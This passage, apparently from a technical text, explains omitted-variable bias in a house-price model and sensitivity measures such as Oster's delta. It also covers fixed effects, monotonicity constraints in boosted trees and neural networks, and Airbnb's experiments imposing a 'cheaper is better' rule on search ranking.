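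Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, developed a method that uses recorded variables to judge the possible effect of unrecorded ones. Researchers often check whether a coefficient stays stable when they add control variables. Oster shows that they also need to check how much more of the outcome the controls explain, because a stable coefficient is not reassuring if the controls explain little.

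One formula from this approach extrapolates from the change that the controls produce:

adjusted slope = slope with controls + change in slope × (variation still unexplained ÷ variation the controls explained)

This version assumes that the unseen variables would explain all the remaining variation in price. In the running example, adding income raises the slope by 0.48, from −2.38 to −1.90. It also raises the explained share of price variation from 67.8% to 71.3%, which leaves 28.7% unexplained. The unexplained share is about 8.1 times the share that income added, so the adjusted slope is −1.90 + 0.48 × 8.1, or about 2. The slope would turn positive if the unseen variables raised the explained share above about 85%.

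The formula recovers the true slope because income in the invented market is just a noisy measure of location. Real controls are rarely just noisy measures of the omitted variable. The formula also assumes that the unseen variables are related to floor area in the same way as the recorded ones, relative to their effects on price. Oster's method expresses this comparison as a number called delta, which is 1 when the two relationships are equal.

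Researchers often report the delta that would reduce a coefficient to zero, and treat the result as robust if that delta is above 1. With income as the control, the delta for floor area is about 0.72, so the developer would have a warning that the negative slope is fragile, even without data on location.

*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) shows that this measure can be far too reassuring. Several coefficients can be consistent with the same delta, so a small increase in delta can make a coefficient of the opposite sign possible even when a coefficient of exactly zero is not. The paper re-examines a study of 229 German towns and cities that found higher Nazi party membership where there were more clubs and associations. Reducing the estimate to exactly zero required a delta of −32, which made the result seem very robust, but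 a delta of only 0.59 was enough to allow a negative effect.

Without a limit on the size of the bias, reversing a sign provably never requires a delta above 1, so no sign would be robust by the usual standard. Researchers can avoid this conclusion by ruling out implausibly large biases. For the German towns, limiting the bias to twice the original estimate raised the delta needed for a reversal only from 0.59 to 0.68. It rose to 2.83 under the added assumption that the unseen variables could increase the explained share of the outcome by at most 30% of its existing value.

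The German study was not unusual. Masten and Poirier analysed 34 regressions from 12 papers in leading economics journals. The median delta needed to bring the estimate to zero was 2.46, but the median needed to reverse its sign was only 1.21, even with the bias limited to ten times the original estimate.

Delta is also hard to interpret because it is a ratio of ratios. It will be 1 whether an unseen variable is ten times as strongly related to both size and price as a recorded one, or ten times as weakly. Measures based on how much variation the unseen variable explains, like the 68% above, avoid this problem, and with them the strength needed to bring the estimate to zero is the same as the strength needed to reverse its sign. They cannot show whether such a variable exists, so a developer would have to ask people who know the market whether anything could be that closely related to the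 size of a home.

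## Repairing the model by adding location or imposing the expected direction

Besides rebalancing the data, a developer who has traced the wrong-signed effect to location can repair the model by giving it each home's location or by forbidding it from lowering the predicted price when floor area rises. In the running example, adding a correct city column changes the slope for floor area from −2.38 to 2, and the model then matches every price.

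### When some of the locations are wrong

That repair works only if the recorded locations are accurate. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong place for 1% of homes, at random. Of every 100 homes recorded as in the city, 99 are there, averaging 60 m² and 570 thousand. The other is a suburban home, typically 140 m² and 330 thousand. It is much larger and cheaper than the rest, so it pulls down the right end of the fitted line. About one in every 100 homes recorded as suburban is a small, expensive city home, which tilts the suburban line the same way.

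Each recorded group is therefore a mixed market of its own, and the omitted-variable formula applies inside it. Let e be the share of wrong records and q = e × (1 − e), which is the variance of true location within a recorded group. City homes are 80 m² smaller on average, so within the group:

- the covariance of size and true location is −80 × q
- the variance of size is 15² + 80² × q, or 225 + 6,400 × q

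Multiplying the covariance by the city premium of 400 and dividing by the variance gives the bias:

slope = 2 − 32,000 × q ÷ (225 + 6,400 × q)

When e is 1%, q is 0.0099 and the slope is 2 − 316.8 ÷ 288.4, or about 0.90.

| Locations recorded wrongly | Slope (thousands per m²) | Estimated city premium (thousands) | Share of price variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 400 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 306 | 92% |
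| 2.4% | about 0 | 228 | 85% |
| 5% | −0.87 | 153 | 79% |
| 10% | −1.60 | 90 | 74% |
| 50% (no information) | −2.38 | 0 | 68% |

The slopes are the same as those for training data with 1%, 5% or 10% city homes, because a recorded group with 1% wrong entries is exactly such a mix. The held-out score in the last column is not enough to judge the repair, because even location labels with 10% errors raise the explained share of price variance from 68% to 74%, although the slope still has the wrong sign.

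The damage is this severe because city and suburban homes hardly overlap in size. If the standard deviation of sizes in each place were 30 m² instead of 15 m², 1% of wrong records would leave a slope of 1.67, and 10% would leave one of about 0.05.

A rough stand-in for location may not be enough. Splitting the homes by buyers' income assigned about 84% of them to the correct location, but the slope stayed at −1.96. Postcodes could fail in the same way if they straddle the city boundary.

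When few locations are wrong, it helps to fit the line by minimising the sum of the absolute prediction errors. Least squares minimises the sum of their squares, which gives a few homes in the wrong group a lot of influence. With 1% of locations wrong and the same variation from haggling as before (a standard deviation of 50 thousand), the slope would be about 1.8 instead of the 0.90 from least squares. With 10% wrong, it would still be negative.

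Large property databases often contain wrong locations. Nolte, Boyle and colleagues (2024), in *Data Practices for Studying the Impacts of Environmental Amenities and Hazards*, examined a nationwide Zillow database built from the records of thousands of local offices in the United States. They list locating properties correctly on the map as one of five common difficulties, and show that how researchers handle such difficulties can meaningfully change their findings. A developer can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of addresses. If all 300 addresses in a sample are right, the rate is probably below 1%, but in this market an error rate that small could still produce a slope less than half the true one.

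### A separate price level for each area

Real markets have more than two places. Economists usually handle this with fixed effects, which give each area its own price level:

price = base price of the home's area + slope × floor area

Training estimates a separate base price for each area and a single slope for all of them. This is equivalent to subtracting each area's average size and price from the size and price of each of its homes, then fitting a line to the differences. Homes are compared only with others in the same area, so anything the whole area shares, such as its schools or its distance from the centre, doesn't affect the slope, even if it was never measured. The city column is the simplest case, with base prices of 450 thousand in the city and 50 thousand in the suburbs.

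Researchers cannot easily tell from real sales how well this works, because nobody knows the true value of each attribute. Kuminoff, Parmeter and Pope (2010), in *Which Hedonic Models Can We Trust*, therefore simulated housing markets. They drew homes from about 104,000 sales in Wake County, North Carolina, gave imaginary households known preferences, and computed prices at which each household would choose a different home. They fitted regressions to markets of 2,000 homes and compared the estimated values of 11 attributes with the true ones.

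In one set of tests, they withheld three neighbourhood variables: median income, the share of residents under 18 and the distance to the nearest shopping centre. The fixed effects gave each census tract its own price level, which meant about 100 levels per market. The table shows the average bias as a percentage of the true value:

| Regression | Nothing withheld | Three variables withheld | Three withheld, fixed effects added |
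|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40% | 81% | 43% |
| Straight line for the logarithm of price | 34% | 71% | 38% |
| Flexible curve (quadratic Box-Cox) | 13% | 71% | 26% |

Fixed effects removed nearly all the extra bias from the straight-line regression. Most of the remaining bias was present before any data was withheld, and came from fitting a straight line to prices that follow a curve. The flexible curve was much more accurate than the straight line when both included fixed effects, but only slightly more accurate when neither did.

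Fixed effects did less well when Kuminoff and colleagues withheld three variables chosen at random from all 11, which included features of the home itself, such as bathrooms. The average bias was then 50% for the straight line and 31% for the flexible curve. Homes in the same tract can have different numbers of bathrooms, so a shared price level cannot account for them. Nor can it account for differences in the condition of each home when a developer's data lack that information.

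The simulations are good evidence for fixed effects because the true values were known and the homes had realistic locations. However, they cover only one county and measure the size of the bias, not how often an estimate had the wrong sign. Kuminoff and colleagues reviewed 69 housing studies published between 1988 and 2008 and found that 58% used fixed effects for places. Half of those defined places as whole cities or counties, so their estimates still included the effects of differences between neighbourhoods.

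A separate base price also assumes that an area adds the same amount to every home in it. That holds for what Banzhaf and Mangum call the ticket, but the rest of an area's premium depends on how much housing the buyer gets. Suppose that in the running example an extra square metre were worth 3 thousand in the city and 2 thousand in the suburbs. A single slope for both areas would be 2.5 thousand, which has the right sign but is too low for the city and too high for the suburbs. The developer could estimate a slope for each area if each had enough sales.

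### How large the areas should be

Abbott and Klaiber (2011), in *An Embarrassment of Riches*, object that fixed effects can introduce bias. Suppose a small park adds 10 thousand to the price of every home in a neighbourhood, because all the residents can use it, and another 5 thousand to the homes beside it. If the model gives each neighbourhood its own price level, that level absorbs the 10 thousand, and the regression estimates the park's value at only 5 thousand. Using data on open space provided by housing developers, they show that this bias can be larger than the omitted-variable bias that fixed effects are supposed to remove.

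Klaiber, Abbott and Smith (2015) met the same difficulty in *Some Like it (Less) Hot*, a later study of what households in Phoenix, Arizona, would pay for cooler nights. Temperature changes gradually across a city, so controlling for the price level of each small area would remove most of the temperature differences they needed. Controlling for the price levels of large areas would keep those differences but would not account for local ones, such as access to walking paths. They combined comparisons within and between areas, and estimated that households would pay $56 a month for a reduction of one degree Fahrenheit.

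How much the objection matters depends on who is using the estimate. An owner who builds an extension doesn't change the neighbours' homes, so the owner needs the effect of size among homes in the same area, which fixed effects estimate. A council deciding whether to create the park needs to count the whole 15 thousand.

Even for floor area, the developer has to choose how large an area to compare homes within. Two districts that each contain 10% of homes from the other side of the city boundary give a slope of −1.60, the same as a location column with 10% errors. Very small areas can make the estimate less precise because their homes vary little in size. With 1,000 sales and the usual haggling, comparing homes within each place gives a slope between about 1.8 and 2.2 in 95% of samples. If the developer compares only homes on the same street, and their sizes have a standard deviation of just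 3 m², the range widens to roughly 1 to 3.

Bishop and colleagues describe choosing the scale of the fixed effects as a trade-off between bias and variance, and suggest mapping how much the attribute varies within and between the candidate areas. In *An alternative to the standard spatial econometric approaches*, von Graevenitz and Panduro found that estimates for several location-related variables were sensitive to this scale. A developer therefore has good reason to try several scales and check whether the slope for floor area stabilizes.

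### Building the direction into the model

A monotonicity constraint lets a model's output move in only one direction as a given input rises. A constrained housing model can't predict a lower price when floor area increases and the other inputs stay the same, so it passes the directional test by construction.

Researchers have proposed methods for imposing the expected direction since at least 1992, according to *Monotonic classification*, a review by Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018). One of its examples is that house prices rise with the number of rooms. The review gives two reasons for using these methods. A constraint makes learning easier by ruling out many possible models, and experts can reject a model that breaks a rule they know to be true.

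Boosted trees predict by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. If no single tree's output falls as floor area rises, their sum can't fall either, so it is enough to constrain each tree. Chipman, George and colleagues (2016), in *High-dimensional nonparametric monotone function estimation using BART*, set out the condition for a related method that also adds up trees. Each tree divides homes into groups and gives every group one value. A group's value must be:

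- no higher than the lowest value among neighbouring groups of larger homes
- no lower than the highest value among neighbouring groups of smaller homes

Software can apply such a rule while it grows the tree. LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, penalises splits that break the constraint and passes the limits from each split down to the ones below it (Watanabe, Kuramata and colleagues, 2021, *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions*). In the invented market, a split at 100 m² would break the constraint because it would give about 570 thousand for the smaller homes and 330 thousand for the larger ones. Developers should still test the result, since the search described earlier found violations even in constrained LightGBM models.

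A neural network passes its inputs through layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the total. An input can push the output the wrong way only through a negative weight. Engineers at the accommodation website Airbnb removed that possibility by squaring the weights, as Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search*. For floor area, the method would work like this:

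1. In the first layer, multiply floor area by the square of its weight. A weight of −3 then acts as 9, so the total can't fall as floor area rises.
2. Apply tanh, an S-shaped function that always rises with its input.
3. Square all the weights in the later layers on floor area's path, so that every step preserves the direction.
4. Send the other features through a separate part of the network with ordinary weights as well, so that they can still combine freely.

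*Prediction Rule Reshaping* (Bonakdarpour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to correct a model after training. The method records the model's predictions for a home as one feature varies, then replaces them with the closest sequence that never falls. In the running example, the flexible model predicts 610, 450 and 290 thousand at 80, 100 and 120 m², so all three predictions become 450 thousand.

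### The constraint without location

The same thing happens when a developer requires the straight-line housing model to have a slope of zero or more without giving it location. Average error grows as the slope moves away from −2.38 in either direction, so the best allowed slope is zero. The model then predicts 450 thousand for every home.

This model passes the directional test for every home but explains none of the variation in price. A lender would be worse off, because the typical error rises from 70 to 124 thousand. For an owner adding 20 m² to a suburban home, the constrained model's answer would be less harmful than the original's but still not useful. The extension raises the home's value by 40 thousand, while the original model predicts a fall of 48 thousand and the constrained model predicts no change.

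A more flexible model does no better under the constraint. Its accuracy without the constraint came from pricing small homes as city homes, and now it can't price small homes highly without pricing all larger homes at least as highly. The best curve is therefore also flat at 450 thousand for almost every size in the market.

A constraint also doesn't make up for an inaccurate location column. With 1% of locations wrong, the slope is already positive, at 0.90, so the constraint changes nothing and the model still undervalues extra space by more than half. With 10% wrong, the constraint moves the slope from −1.60 to zero. The model then predicts 546 thousand for every home recorded as in the city and 354 thousand for every other home.

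A constraint is more useful when noise causes the wrong sign. In the earlier example of ten suburban sales, a few samples produce a negative slope. A constrained model would give a slope of zero for those samples, which is closer to the true slope, and would not change the others.

### Housing trials

Trials on real sales mostly test the second situation, because their models already included location. Chipman and colleagues used 128 house sales from three neighbourhoods. The inputs were neighbourhood, size, number of bedrooms and whether the house was brick. They compared linear regression, BART (a method that adds up many small trees) and monotone BART, which applies the rule above to all four inputs.

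All three models fitted the sales about equally well. Ordinary BART sometimes predicted a lower price for a larger but otherwise identical house, while monotone BART never did. Linear regression had already found a clearly positive effect of size, about $43,000 per 1,000 square feet (93 m²), so these drops in predicted price look more like noise from a small sample than the effect of an omitted variable.

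Chipman and colleagues also simulated data in which the true relation never fell. Ordinary and monotone BART were equally accurate on new cases when there was little noise, but monotone BART was clearly better as the noise increased. This fits the idea that a correct constraint makes up for weak data.

The constraint on bedrooms is harder to defend. Ordinary BART sometimes predicted a lower price when a house of the same size had an extra bedroom, and Chipman and colleagues find the constrained version more appealing. But the Tallahassee sales described earlier suggest that dividing the same space into more rooms can lower the price. If so, the constraint would prevent the model from learning a real effect, and the model would pass a test based on a wrong expectation.

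Their trial with 1,000 used Mercedes cars shows how easily this can happen. They expected a variable called "feature count" to lower a car's price and constrained the model to match, then found that they had misunderstood the variable. They left the mistake in the published analysis because such mistakes are realistic.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues used a much larger set of 206,820 properties from Zillow. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, to predict each sale price, then corrected the forest in two ways. The average error was 2.594% before correction, the same after one method, and 2.588% after the other, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

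This is good evidence that a constraint need not reduce accuracy, but it is weak evidence about Jordan's example. Bonakdarpour and colleagues constrained the effect of the list price, not floor area. Sellers already take location into account when they set a list price, and the model also received the city and metropolitan area. With so much information about location, the forest was unlikely to learn a false relation even without the constraint.

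Watanabe and colleagues found that constraining the direction of some features' effects improved accuracy. They predicted house prices in 20,640 parts of California and constrained three of nine features, including residents' median income and the average number of rooms. The typical error rose from about $31,300 to $39,200 on the training data but fell from about $50,500 to $48,300 on held-out data, because the constraint stopped the model from learning noise. The improvement of about 4% comes from a single division of the data, so some of it may be due to chance.

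Constraints did not reduce accuracy in the 2026 bladder cancer study described earlier either. In all of these trials, the constraint agreed with the data or conflicted with them only a little. None of them tested a case where the data strongly support the wrong direction because a variable is missing. The invented market is such a case, and there the constrained model loses all its accuracy.

### "Cheaper is better" at Airbnb

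Airbnb's engineers imposed an expected direction on a search model used by millions of people and measured the result. When a guest enters a place, dates and a number of guests, the model scores and ranks the available homes, or listings. It learned from pairs of listings in which a guest had booked one but not the other.

The engineers noticed that guests tended to book listings cheaper than the median of their search results. They suspected that the model ranked expensive listings too high. From their knowledge of the domain, they expected guests to prefer the cheaper of two otherwise identical listings. They could not tell whether the neural network had learned this preference, so they decided to build it in.

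They tried three versions and compared each with the existing model in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others get the old one.

The first version took price out of the network and subtracted a separate price term from the score:

score = network output − tanh(w × P + b)

P is the logarithm of the listing's price relative to the median price. After training, w was 0.33 and b was −0.9, so a higher price always lowered the score. The average price in search results fell by 5.7%, but bookings fell by 1.5%. The engineers thought price has to be judged together with a listing's other features, which this formula prevented. The new model ranked booked listings less well even on its own training data, which supports their explanation.

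The second version put price back into the network and squared the weights. Price could now interact with the other features, but a higher price could never raise the score. Bookings fell by 1.6%.

The third version replaced the rule with a hint. Training normally penalised the model for ranking the booked listing below the other one. The engineers added a penalty for ranking the cheaper listing below the more expensive one:

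total penalty = α × booking penalty + (1 − α) × price penalty

They made α as small as they could without reducing the model's accuracy on logged searches. In the live test, the average price in search results fell by 3.3% and bookings fell by 0.67%. The problem had not appeared in the logged searches because the logs contained only the top results of past searches, while the live model had to rank every available listing.

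The engineers then plotted how the old model's score for each listing in a search changed as they varied its price. The scores already fell as price rose, both in that search and in others they picked at random, so the old model would have passed the directional test. It didn't have the fault the constraints were meant to correct. Haldar and colleagues concluded that using the constraints to push prices down further had sacrificed quality.

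That left the original question of why guests booked below the median price. When the engineers grouped the searches by city, they found that the gap was much larger in less popular cities, many of them in developing markets. They suspected that because most of the training data came from bookings in popular cities, the model had learned a balance of price and quality that suited those cities and applied it everywhere.

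Unlike in Jordan's example, location was among the model's inputs, but it had little influence. Both listings in a training pair come from the same search, so they share the same location, dates and number of guests. If the location adds 5 points to every listing's score, it cannot change which of the two ranks higher. Location can affect the ranking only by changing how the model weighs price or other features. Removing the search details from the old model hardly affected its accuracy, which suggests that it had learned little about how to adjust those weights to the search.

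The engineers redesigned the model so that the search details would affect the ranking. One network turned the details of the search and the guest into 100 numbers that represented an ideal listing. Another turned each actual listing into 100 numbers, and the model ranked listings by how close they were to the ideal. Training moved booked listings closer to the ideal and the others further away.

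| Version | Change in average price of results | Change in bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate price term | −5.7% | −1.5% |
| Squared weights | not given | −1.6% |
| Penalty for ranking cheaper listings lower | −3.3% | −0.67% |
| Redesign around an ideal listing | −2.3% | +0.6% |

The redesign also lowered prices, although no one had designed it to, and it broke the engineers' original rule. A lower price still raised the score for most average listings, but for some high-quality listings the score peaked at a certain price and fell on either side, so cutting the price could lower the listing's rank. A strict directional test would therefore have rejected this model, even though guests responded to it best.

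The changes in bookings were measured in live tests, but the explanation for them is still a hypothesis. Haldar and colleagues did not show that the dominance of popular cities caused the price gap, for example by retraining the old model on a different mix of cities. The redesign also changed how the whole model worked, so it may have helped for reasons unrelated to location. Haldar and colleagues were reassured by the price plots, by how the model grouped similar searches and by how prices moved across cities, but they wrote that none of this was "hard evidence". If they are right, bookings should have risen most in the less popular cities, which could be checked directly.

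They next improved the model by adding an omitted variable, each listing's position on the page. Guests are more likely to notice listings near the top, so position affects whether they book a listing. Early versions of the model relied heavily on low prices and put cheap listings near the top, where guests booked them more often. A later model trained on those bookings without the positions would attribute some of the effect of position to low price, just as the housing model attributes the effect of the city to small size.

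The engineers gave the model each listing's position during training and set it to zero for every listing when ranking new searches. At first this made the rankings worse, because the model had learned to rely on position to judge how good a listing was. Hiding the position at random in 15% of training cases reduced that reliance. In the live test, bookings rose by 0.7% and revenue by 1.8%. Haldar and colleagues interpret the larger rise in revenue as a sign that earlier models had overestimated how much guests prefer low prices. If so, the engineers had first tried to correct the opposite error, an underestimate of that preference.
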